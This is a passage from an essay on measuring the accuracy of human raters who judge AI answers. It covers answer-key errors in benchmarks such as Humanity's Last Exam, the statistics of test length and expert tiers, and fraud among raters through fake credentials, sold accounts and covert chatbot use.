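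Even diagnoses with established definitions can divide experts. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and five to seven agreed on another 37.4%. For the remaining 9.1%, where they agreed least, the most experienced pathologist decided the label.

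### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA's experts agreed with only about 74% of the official answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder benchmark of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists, has had more thorough audits.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature, using human reviewers and AI. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

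The way the makers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They accepted a question only if leading models' answers didn't match the key, so a question with a wrong key could get through because the models answered it correctly. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models answer 80% of the others correctly and never match a wrong key. The filter would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers came next, but the makers did not expect them to fully check each solution.

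The makers, led by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Students from top American universities had audited two samples of 200 questions, and the makers had removed or revised questions after the first audit. They estimate that experts disagree with the final key on 15.4% of questions. A separate review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health found disagreement on about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method and result.

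The exam's makers also give reasons why an outside reviewer may wrongly reject an answer. A reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the question, or may look for a perfect answer when the question asks for the most plausible option. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the answer may not be in the literature. The first two are good reasons to use several reviewers and let the question's writer respond. The third is less reassuring, because if nobody else can check an answer, the key relies on one expert's word for it. The makers have since paid people to report errors and plan a regularly updated version of the exam.

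In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and the in-house experts settled on a version.

Zhai and colleagues approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, so these counts don't mean that most of the original answers were wrong. But on the questions where they changed the wording or the answer, models' scores rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points. Some of that rise may come from using models to help find the errors, which could have moved the key towards the answers models tend to give.

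One correction concerned a method in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the words the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all, because rounding differences in the hardware can change the results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly all, the theoretical answer. An engineer who accounted for the rounding differences would have been right under the old key but wrong under the new one. Rewording the question might have been a better fix.

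The audit also shows which fields have the answer keys that are hardest to check. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors judged about 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid, and were uncertain about the rest. In engineering and the humanities and social sciences, they were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. The uncertain share was nearly as high in physics, so the sciences were not uniformly easier to check than the humanities. Zhai and colleagues also chose not to attempt repairs in fields where they thought correctness was hard to establish, which made the uncertain group larger.

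### What a faulty key does to a good rater

Suppose that raters approve or reject each answer, and that the key has the wrong verdict on a share *e* of the items. A rater scores a mark by being right where the key is right or wrong where the key is wrong. If the rater's true accuracy is *a*, the expected score *m* is:

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of items, an expert who is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. The table also shows key error rates of 15% and 29%, close to two of the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam.

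| Errors in the key | Expert (95% accurate) | Novice (70% accurate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 10% | 86% | 66% | 20 points |
| 15% | 81.5% | 64% | 17.5 points |
| 29% | 68.9% | 58.4% | 10.5 points |

If the errors are random, the expert still scores higher on average than less expert raters, but can easily miss a fixed pass mark. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 18, the expert would pass 92% of the time with a perfect key and only 46% of the time with the 10% error rate. An evaluator who knows the key's error rate, e, can estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy, m, as (m − e) / (1 − 2e). For a measured accuracy of 86%, this gives 95%. The formula corrects the average but can't identify which of an individual's lost marks were undeserved.

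Errors in the key are worse when novices share them. Suppose that 10 of 100 replies are persuasive but wrong, and that they fooled both the key's writer and most novices. A typical novice approves nine of these 10 and judges 75% of the other 90 correctly. The novice's true accuracy is 68.5%, but their score against the key is 76.5%. The expert still scores 86%, so the gap shrinks from 26.5 points to 9.5.

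Raising the pass mark makes this worse. When the key is wrong on 10 of 100 replies, a rater who judged all 100 correctly would score only 90%. A 95% pass mark for the expert tier would therefore exclude that rater and admit only people who agreed with at least five of the key's 10 mistakes.

### Repairing the key by letting experts confer

If several experts answer separately, the evaluator can take a majority vote or let them discuss their disagreements (adjudication). Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two methods on 1,958 retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

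The individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases which that consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their first grades caught 88.1%. The specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion, so a rater who spotted those cases would have lost marks under a key based on a simple vote.

The discussions let specialists point out tiny bulges in blood vessels that others had missed, or explain that a suspicious dot was dust on the lens. The specialists also agreed on sharper definitions of the boundaries between grades. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice, so a good doctor who used the ordinary definitions might lose marks against this key.

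Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as the truth, so their study can't show whether the discussions made the grades more accurate. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues used a stronger design in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Two separate groups of radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays, with three people from each group reading each image. Each trio then discussed its disagreements anonymously online. If discussion makes a key more reliable, the two groups should agree more with each other afterwards.

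| Finding | Alpha between two individuals | Between two majority votes | Between two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement for every finding, but discussion improved it much further only for fractures and fluid. Discussion probably helped with fractures because most of those disagreements arose when someone overlooked a crack, and people usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture whenever any one of the three had seen it worked as well as discussion (0.75). Disagreements about nodules are harder to settle by pointing, because people may see the same faint spot and disagree about whether it matters.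 On one X-ray, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

An evaluator writing a key for replies about medicines could borrow this procedure. Three pharmacists would mark each reply separately, then read each other's anonymous reasons and mark it again. If one had noticed a dangerous dose, the others would probably agree at once. If they still disagreed after two rounds, the evaluator could record the reply as disputed instead of forcing a verdict. Duggan and colleagues found that 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds, so further discussion would often waste time.

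Many developers of medical AI do less than this. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 sets of eye images that developers used to test their products. Of these sets, 17% had only one grader labelling the images, and for about a third the developers did not specify how many graders they had used.

### Keys that don't rest on opinion

Evaluators can check some difficult work without relying on expert opinion. A computer can run a program or check each step of a formal proof, and an election forecast will eventually turn out right or wrong. Someone has to design the check, but anyone can repeat it, so a rater without credentials can use it to show that an expert is wrong.

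These checks have gaps too. A faulty program may pass every test written for it, and a proof may be valid but prove a slightly different statement from the one in the question. Outcomes take time, and one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a reply was right, because a patient may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice.

An evaluator can also make a key without a panel by planting errors, but it knows about only the mistake it inserted. If the original reply already contained an error, a rater who noticed it would lose a mark for rejecting the "correct" copy. Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, which may not include those a new model makes.

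The simplest fix is to drop disputed items. Keeping only the skin lesions on which all eight pathologists agreed would make the key more trustworthy, but it would remove almost half the cases, including most of those that could distinguish a very good pathologist from an average one. A compromise is to keep some disputed items and give partial credit, so that a rater who agrees with five of the eight experts gets five-eighths of a mark.

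### What a tier can mean without a key

Even after these repairs, some tasks have no usable key, such as judging whether a counsellor's reply was empathetic, a research idea is worth pursuing, or an essay is moving. Some practical questions also lack one, including the earlier question about stopping methotrexate before a hip operation, if specialists disagree on the answer.

The defenders of credentials are right about these tasks, but that doesn't show that a credentialed tier is more accurate, because there is nothing to measure accuracy against. An evaluator can still say that raters in a tier usually match a particular panel's judgements on stated criteria. For counselling, this might mean that a rater's scores correlate at 0.6 or more with the average scores of 15 named counsellors. Readers can then decide whether they trust that panel. The evaluator can't tell whether a rater who often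 disagrees with the panel is worse or better than it.

Evaluators can also often separate the parts of a task that have an answer key. Specialists may disagree about stopping methotrexate before the operation, but they should all reject a reply that gets the usual dose wrong or says kidney function doesn't matter. A rater could therefore qualify for the expert tier on the facts in a reply, while the evaluator reports their opinion of the overall advice separately, as one specialist's view.

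## How many answers does it take to place a rater?

Even with a perfect answer key, luck puts some raters in the wrong tier. A lay rater may happen to be tested on the few dosing errors she knows about, and a good pharmacist may miss errors he would usually catch. Luck matters less in a longer test. How long the test needs to be depends mostly on how much the tiers differ in skill and how common experts are among the applicants.

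### What luck does to a 20-item test

Suppose that experts judge 85% of answers correctly, everyone else judges 70% correctly, and the pass mark is 80%. Suppose also that the key has no mistakes, that people within a group are equally accurate, and that getting one item right doesn't change a rater's chance on the next. An applicant needs at least 16 right out of 20, and the chance of getting exactly *k* right is:

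P(k) = C(20, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Here *a* is the person's accuracy and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items they get right. There are 4,845 ways to get 16 right. For an expert, each has a probability of 0.85¹⁶ × 0.15⁴, and together they come to 18.2%. The same sum for the other passing scores gives:

| Right out of 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | Total who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
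| Experts | 18.2% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 83.0% |
| Others | 13.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 23.8% |

So the test fails one expert in six and passes almost a quarter of the others. With 100 items and the same pass mark, 93% of the experts pass and only 2% of the others. The standard deviation of a score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for *n* items. For the others, that is 10 percentage points with 20 items and 4.6 points with 100. To pass, they must score at least 10 points above their average by chance, which happens much less often with 100 items than with 20.

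An evaluator can turn this around and ask how many items would pass 95% of the experts and fail 95% of the others. If a₁ is the experts' accuracy and a₀ the others', the answer is roughly:

n = (1.645 × (√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + √(a₀(1 − a₀))) / (a₁ − a₀))²

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. The evaluator also has to set the pass mark at the right point between the two groups. Separating raters who get 85% of items right from those who get 70% right takes about 80 items. Separating 90% from 60% takes only about 20, while separating 85% from 80% takes about 620. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred known-answer items for a system that sets raters' pay by their results. Only the upper end of that range would be enough to separate the 85% and 70% groups.

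These figures are optimistic if a rater's mistakes come in clusters. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), an AI model checked short answers to 15 science questions against lists of points. The model gave usable verdicts on 13 of the questions, and 46 of its 85 errors were on three of those. If items come in groups of *m* and a rater's results within a group have correlation ρ, *n* items count as only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. For example, 100 replies in groups of five about the same drug, with a correlation of 0.2, count as about 56.

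Some real tests are so short that one answer can decide a rater's tier. Zhang and colleagues asked 18 yes-or-no questions in their first test, and a single mistake separated gold workers from silver. If mistakes were independent, a worker with 95% accuracy would have had about a 40% chance of gold, 38% of silver and 23% of bronze. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues needed at least eight completed tasks, or 32 scores, from a worker to distinguish the scores from random noise.

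With ten items, even the wording of the pass rule matters. Hazra and colleagues describe the pass mark as at least 8 out of 10 for students but more than 8 for crowd raters. A rater who is right 85% of the time would have an 82% chance of passing under the first rule and a 54% chance under the second.

### When experts are rare

The pass rates don't tell an evaluator how many of the people in the expert tier are experts. That also depends on the base rate, the share of experts among the applicants. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are experts, the results with an 80% pass mark are:

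| Items in the test | Experts who pass (of 100) | Others who pass (of 900) | Experts' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 345 | 19% |
| 20 | 83 | 214 | 28% |
| 50 | 88 | 71 | 55% |
| 100 | 93 | 15 | 86% |

After the 20-item test, almost three-quarters of the "expert" tier are not experts. Most experts are placed in the tier, but they are a small group, and they are outnumbered by the quarter of a large group of non-experts who are placed there too. Lengthening the test from 20 items to 100 adds only ten experts to the tier but keeps out about 200 non-experts.

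A larger share of experts among the applicants helps too. If half of the applicants were experts, 78% of those who passed the 20-item test would be experts. This is a good reason to check credentials before testing, as OpenAI did for *GDPval*, even if credentials predict accuracy only moderately well.

A low pass rate can make a test look more selective than it is. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), candidates had to judge 20 samples that experts had already annotated, and 167 of 787 passed (21%). If 787 non-experts who each answered correctly 70% of the time took the 20-item test described above, about 187 would pass (24%). The paper's test was probably more informative, because candidates ranked six summaries of each document instead of giving a single right-or-wrong answer. But we can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the people who passed were better than the rest.

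### How misplacement hides the gap between tiers

Evaluators usually want tiers so that they can compare them. Suppose that experts approve 10% of wrong answers and the others approve 40%, a true gap of 30 points. (If both groups approve 80% of correct answers and half of all answers are wrong, this gives the accuracies of 85% and 70% used above.)

After the 20-item test, 28% of the upper tier are experts, so the tier approves 0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 40% = 31.6% of wrong answers. The lower tier contains the 17 experts who failed and 686 others, and approves 39.3%. The evaluator therefore sees a gap of about 8 points. After the 100-item test, the figures are 14.1% and 39.8%, a gap of about 26 points. In general:

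apparent gap = true gap × (experts' share of the upper tier − experts' share of the lower tier)

Most of the wrong answers that the "expert" tier approved were approved by non-experts who had passed by luck, so an evaluator who saw the tier approve almost a third of the wrong answers might mistakenly conclude that the model's mistakes fool experts. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. The number of raters needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so for tiers of a given size, detecting a gap of 8 points instead of 30 takes roughly 15 times as many raters.

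If the evaluator knows both shares, it can recover the true gap by dividing the apparent gap by the difference between the shares. After the 20-item test, however, this multiplies both the apparent gap and its random error by about four.

### Would the same people pass again?

People who design educational tests have studied these errors for decades. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) distinguish classification consistency, the share of people who would get the same result on two equivalent tests, from classification accuracy, the share whose result matches the one their true score would earn.

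In the example with 1,000 applicants, 65% would get the same result on a second 20-item test, compared with 58% by chance alone. With 100 items, 96% would get the same result. The 20-item test places 77% of people correctly, but rejecting everyone would place 90% correctly. Lee and Harris mention a similar problem when 95% of a population has mastered a subject, since calling everyone a master would be right 95% of the time. An evaluator should therefore look separately at how many people the test places too high and too low. The 20-item test places 21.4% of all applicants too high and 1.7% too low.

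Real tests can do better than this example, because many people are far from the pass mark. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, split an 80-item multiple-choice exam into two balanced halves and compared the results of 3,000 people. With a pass mark that about 30% reached, 87% got the same result on both halves. On a different exam, with 31 items in each half and a pass mark that about half reached, 77% did. Everyone took both halves in one sitting, so neither figure accounts for differences from one day to another.

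The errors are most common among people close to the pass mark. These are the chances of reaching 80% for raters of different true accuracy:

| True accuracy | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with 20 items | 24% | 41% | 63% | 83% | 96% |
| Passes with 100 items | 2% | 15% | 56% | 93% | 99.9% |

Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 80% has close to an even chance of passing, no matter how long the test is. That may not matter much, because a rater at 79% and one at 81% are almost equally useful. Passing a rater at 70% is a much worse mistake, and a longer test makes it less likely.

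The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Reliability/Precision* (2014) call for test makers to report the share of people who would get the same result twice, and how much scores vary by chance near each pass mark. Test makers don't have to test everyone twice to estimate that share. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, described a method that needs only one test. It calculates how many equally hard right-or-wrong items would be as reliable as the real test, estimates how true scores vary among the people who took it, and then predicts how often people with each true score would land on either side of the pass mark. In Lee and colleagues' first example, the method's estimates of consistency were only 0.4 to 2.2 points below the actual figure.

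The method measures whether a result would hold up with different items, which is what an evaluator needs to know about a rater. It doesn't measure whether the answer key is right or whether the person made a mistake on the items used. When Zhu applied it to a set of verdicts that contained no errors, it gave an accuracy of only 75–85%.

### Why top scorers slip back

People who pass a test usually do worse on the next one, even if their skill hasn't changed. In the example with 1,000 applicants, those who pass the 20-item test average 84% on it, but their true accuracy averages 74%, so their expected average on a second set of items is 74%. The roughly two dozen people who score 19 or 20 average 96% on the first set and would be expected to average 81% on the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An evaluator who doesn't expect it might think that its new experts have become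 careless.

The same thing happens in reverse to people who do badly. If an evaluator retrains everyone who fails and then tests them again, their average will rise even if the training was useless. The evaluator would need to leave some of them untrained for comparison.

To allow for regression to the mean, an evaluator can move each score part of the way towards the group's average, which is called shrinkage. A common method describes the raters' true accuracies with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β). For a rater who gets *x* of *n* items right, the estimate is:

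estimated accuracy = (α + x) / (α + β + n)

Suppose α = 15 and β = 5, so the average rater is right 75% of the time. Gita gets 18 out of 20 right and Hugo gets 90 out of 100. Both score 90%, but the estimate treats each of them as having judged 20 more answers with average accuracy, which gives Gita 33/40 = 82.5% and Hugo 105/120 = 87.5%. The chance that Gita's true accuracy is at least 80% is about 69%, compared with 99% for Hugo.

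The evaluator can estimate α and β from all the raters' scores. With these values, scores on a 20-item test would have a standard deviation of 13.4 points. About half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would come from real differences between raters and half from luck, so Gita's score moves halfway to the average. In general, the weight on a rater's own score is n / (α + β + n).

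Choosing which average to use is harder. Suppose pharmacists average 85% and other applicants 70%, and the evaluator shrinks each person's score towards their own group's average, with the same weight as before. A pharmacist who gets 18 out of 20 then has an estimate of 87.5%, while an applicant without a licence who gets the same score has 80%. Using group averages is more accurate on average if those averages are right, but it can put two people with identical results in different tiers. The unlicensed applicant could fairly object that the test was supposed to let them prove themselves. With 90 out of 100 right, the estimates would be 89.2% and 86.7%, so more items would mostly settle the dispute.

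### Stopping when the result is clear

An adaptive test can stop as soon as an applicant's result is clear enough, whereas a fixed test gives a clearly weak applicant as many items as a borderline one. The best-known method for deciding when to stop is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

In the running example, an expert is 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 times as likely as anyone else to get an item right, and half as likely to get it wrong (0.15/0.30). Taking logarithms lets the evaluator add up the evidence:

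1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.194 for each right answer and subtract 0.693 for each wrong one.
3. Put the applicant in the expert tier if the total reaches 4.04, and turn them down if it falls to −2.70.

The two limits are meant to match the error rates of the 100-item test. They are ln(0.934/0.0165) and ln(0.066/0.984), where 0.934 and 0.066 are the shares of experts who pass and fail that test, and 0.0165 and 0.984 are the corresponding shares of non-experts. An applicant who gets the first four items wrong is placed as a non-expert after those four, and one who makes no mistakes is placed as an expert after 21. On average, it takes about 60 items to place an expert and 40 to place a non-expert, instead of 100.

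The savings are smaller for people between the two groups. For a rater who is right 78% of the time, right and wrong answers roughly cancel out, so that person would need about 90 items on average and would then pass about 40% of the time. An evaluator should set a maximum number of items and decide in advance what to do with people who reach it.

*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test to choose which workers to use as well as when to stop. An adaptive test of raters could similarly choose the next item based on the applicant's earlier answers.

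The evaluator must set the stopping rule before seeing any answers. Letting people retake an ordinary test until they pass means stopping when the result looks good. If people who are right 70% of the time can take three different 20-item tests, 56% of them will pass at least one.

AERA accepts lower reliability for decisions that someone can reverse or that other evidence will back up. An evaluator could therefore use a 20-item test to place raters in a provisional tier and hidden items to place them permanently, as long as it doesn't report ratings from provisionally placed raters as expert ratings.

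### Placing and comparing raters on the same items

Suppose 200 raters each have a 75% chance of judging any item correctly. They judge 20 items, and the evaluator puts the better-scoring half in an expert tier and the rest in a novice tier. On those 20 items, the expert tier will be about 15 points more accurate than the novice tier, although the raters are all equally skilled. The gap appears because the evaluator compares the tiers on the same items used to sort them, which gives an advantage to raters who were lucky on those items. Hartmann's high performers had the same advantage.

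The evaluator can avoid this problem by using one set of items to place raters and another to compare the tiers. In the example, the gap on new items would be zero on average. The evaluator should divide the items at random, or at least give both sets the same mix of topics and difficulty. If items are scarce, it can use one half to place raters and the other to compare them, then swap the halves and average the two results. But each placement then relies on half as many items, so more raters end up in the wrong tier and the gap between tiers shrinks.

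Some comparisons are uninformative even when raters are placed using one set of items and compared on another. If an evaluator forms tiers by accuracy, the upper tier should also be more accurate on similar new items, so finding this shows only that the placement worked. But the placement doesn't determine whether a new model misleads novices more than the old one did. An evaluator could study this by placing raters using answers from other models, then comparing how each tier's approval of wrong answers changes between the old model and the new one.

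### Three tiers or a score

Three tiers need two pass marks, and each creates its own borderline cases. If the pass marks are 70% for intermediate and 80% for expert, a rater whose true accuracy is 75% belongs in the middle of the intermediate tier. A 20-item test would place that rater correctly only 37% of the time. They would land in the expert tier 41% of the time and the novice tier 21% of the time. A 100-item test would place them correctly 75% of the time.

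Sorting raters into tiers also discards information in their scores. Raters at 80% and 98% are both experts, while one at 79% is not. If true accuracy follows a bell curve, splitting raters into two equal tiers weakens accuracy's correlation with anything else by about 20%, and splitting them into three equal tiers weakens it by about 11%. To make up for this, an evaluator would need roughly 57% more raters with two tiers and 26% more with three.

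An evaluator who only wants a good combined verdict may not need to place anyone. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied workers who estimate quantities such as prices, where known-answer items reveal whether someone tends to guess too high or too low. If each worker answers *k* such items and *r* workers estimate each real quantity, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is proportional to:

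(1/r) × (1 + 1/k)

Going from one known-answer item to ten cuts the second factor from 2 to 1.1, but going from ten to 100 cuts it only to 1.01. Every extra item also uses up an answer that could have gone to real work. The best number is therefore around the square root of each worker's total, or about 10 out of 100. Ten items are enough here because the errors in different workers' scores partly cancel when the evaluator combines many workers, but they would be far too few to place one person in a tier. The rule may not apply exactly to right-or-wrong verdicts.

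*Cheaper and Better* (2015) also used only ten control questions per worker, in a simulation with 31 workers and two possible labels for each item. A weighted vote among fewer than ten well-chosen workers was more accurate than a weighted vote that used the whole budget on the top scorers.

Tiers still have practical advantages. An evaluator has to decide who may judge the hardest answers and who gets higher pay, and those decisions need a cutoff. "Experts rejected this answer and novices approved it" is also easier to understand than a regression coefficient. A raw score can look more precise than it is, since a difference between 84% and 86% on 100 items means very little.

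On balance, it makes sense to keep the scores, which an evaluator can't recover from tiers, and merge them into tiers only for decisions and summaries. An evaluator can easily fix the false precision by giving each score a margin of error, as Sachdeva and Boudol do when they use a Rasch model to place AI raters on a scale of severity. Analysts can then check whether a finding depends on where the evaluator set the boundaries between tiers.

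Readers need enough detail to judge what a tier means. For the 100-item test in the running example, an evaluator could publish:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | 100 replies about medicines, half of them wrong |
| Pass mark | 80 right |
| People tested and passed | 1,000 tested, 108 passed |
| Scores of everyone tested | Average 71.5%, standard deviation 6.4 points |
| Estimated share who would get the same result again | 96% |
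| Upper tier's errors on separate items | Approves 14% of wrong answers, rejects 20% of correct ones |

The two kinds of error need separate figures because overall accuracy can hide a strong bias. The AI judge in Zhu's study got only 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, but it accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected just 0.1% of the points that were present.

Many measures of reliability depend on the spread of scores. In simulations, Zhu kept a judge's error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Similarly, a test will look more reliable if the people who take it range from beginners to senior pharmacists than if they are all pharmacists, even if it measures each person equally well.

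The number of raters in each tier matters just as much, because a small tier can easily include someone who doesn't belong there. If an evaluator randomly picks five people who passed the 100-item test, there is only a 48% chance that all five are experts.

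## Can a tier be faked, and how long does it last?

The calculations about luck assume that applicants are honest and that their skill doesn't change. But a "pharmacist" might be someone else using a pharmacist's account, or might ask a chatbot for every verdict. A real pharmacist who earned her tier last year may also miss the mistakes that this year's models make.

Hidden questions with known answers are probably the best protection against both faked and outdated tiers, because they test whoever is doing the work now. Licences, entrance tests and track records are evidence of past ability, possibly someone else's. But hidden questions keep this advantage only if the evaluator keeps replacing them, and they won't expose a rater who gets the right answers from a chatbot.

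### Unchecked degrees, sold accounts and impostors

Faking a credential is easy if nobody checks it. Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to help train Google's AI systems, supposedly using experts in relevant fields. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents that describe "spam" in the programme between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that a former manager told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything.

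A company can also hire real experts and then give the work to other people. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, cites a year-long investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored. The investigation alleges that Scale recruited thousands of highly qualified people as "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while others did the tasks for minimal pay. If so, checking the recruits' degrees would not have exposed the problem. An evaluator who buys ratings needs to know who judged each answer as well as who the vendor hired.

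AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in rater accounts, including accounts on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. Sellers offer accounts registered in richer countries, where pay is higher. Some account owners hire a person in a poorer country to do the work and split the earnings. One dealer claimed to get ten new accounts a day, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These claims are hard to verify, and some of the sales are scams. The reporters paid one seller $100 and never received an account.

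Outlier did not directly answer AlgorithmWatch's questions about who was doing the work. It said every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them when necessary.

Someone working on another person's account may still be a good rater. One of the Kenyan workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch specialised in mathematics. But the credentials and entrance test result would be the account owner's, and the track record might combine several people's work. Hidden questions would at least measure the skill of whoever was answering them.

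Impostors have also targeted expert networks, companies that arrange paid conversations between specialists and investors. In *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, Hoffman (2026) reported for Semafor in October that these networks were adding identity checks and questions meant to expose AI avatars. Their recruits advise investors rather than rate AI answers, but evaluators who interview raters by video face the same risk. Checking identity once isn't enough, because someone else could do the work later. A Deloitte executive told Fortune (2024) that clients were asking how they could know that the person they interviewed was still the one "behind the keyboard" four months later.

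### Real raters who use AI

A rater can also pass every identity check and then use a chatbot to judge the answers. In September 2026, several reports said that OpenAI contractors had been dismissed for using AI. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for the original report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

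Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) supports looking at the pattern, since it found signs of AI use both in individual answers and across a person's full set. Landymore reports that Scale, by contrast, had recommended a detector called ZeroGPT to its supervisors.

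Banning AI doesn't ensure that raters make an effort. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden questions would quickly expose this person, unless they rated well enough on other days to keep their average up.

### Why remote entrance tests are the most exposed

Applicants have a strong reason to score well, and a dishonest one can have an AI model answer an unsupervised test. Models now do better than specialists on many short written questions, including those in the GPQA benchmark, so a high score on a remote test may reflect the model's ability rather than the applicant's.

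In the earlier example, 83% of experts passed a 20-item test with an 80% pass mark. A novice who copied answers from a chatbot that was 93% accurate would pass 99% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 90% would hurt honest experts more than copiers, because only 40% of the experts would pass, compared with 84% of the copiers.

A longer test doesn't solve this either. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 applicants are experts, but that one in ten of the other 900 copies the chatbot:

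| Test | Experts' share of those who pass if nobody copies | If one in ten non-experts copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 28% | 23% |
| 100 items | 86% | 47% |

A 100-item test screens out almost everyone who would pass by luck, but none of the people who copy answers. Supervision makes copying harder, which is a fair argument for relying on credentials such as a pharmacist's license, since the licensing exam was supervised.

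How raters reach their verdicts matters even when the verdicts are right. A developer could ask a chatbot directly for much less money, and hires people partly to catch what models miss. If a rater relies on a chatbot that resembles the model under test, the chatbot may well approve that model's persuasive mistakes.

Evaluators can catch raters who copy chatbot answers by including known-answer questions that experts get right and current chatbots get wrong. These questions take work to find, and the next generation of models may answer them correctly.

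### How common is AI use?

Good figures for people who rate AI answers are hard to find, but there are estimates for other online work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a research abstract. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated around 30%.

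Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so AI use may have been lower for other tasks, but models have become much better and more popular since then. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a major platform admitted using AI for open-ended survey questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a more recent pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as pasting in their own draft.

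Raters who click "correct" or "incorrect" are harder to catch than people who write summaries, because a click leaves no text to analyse.

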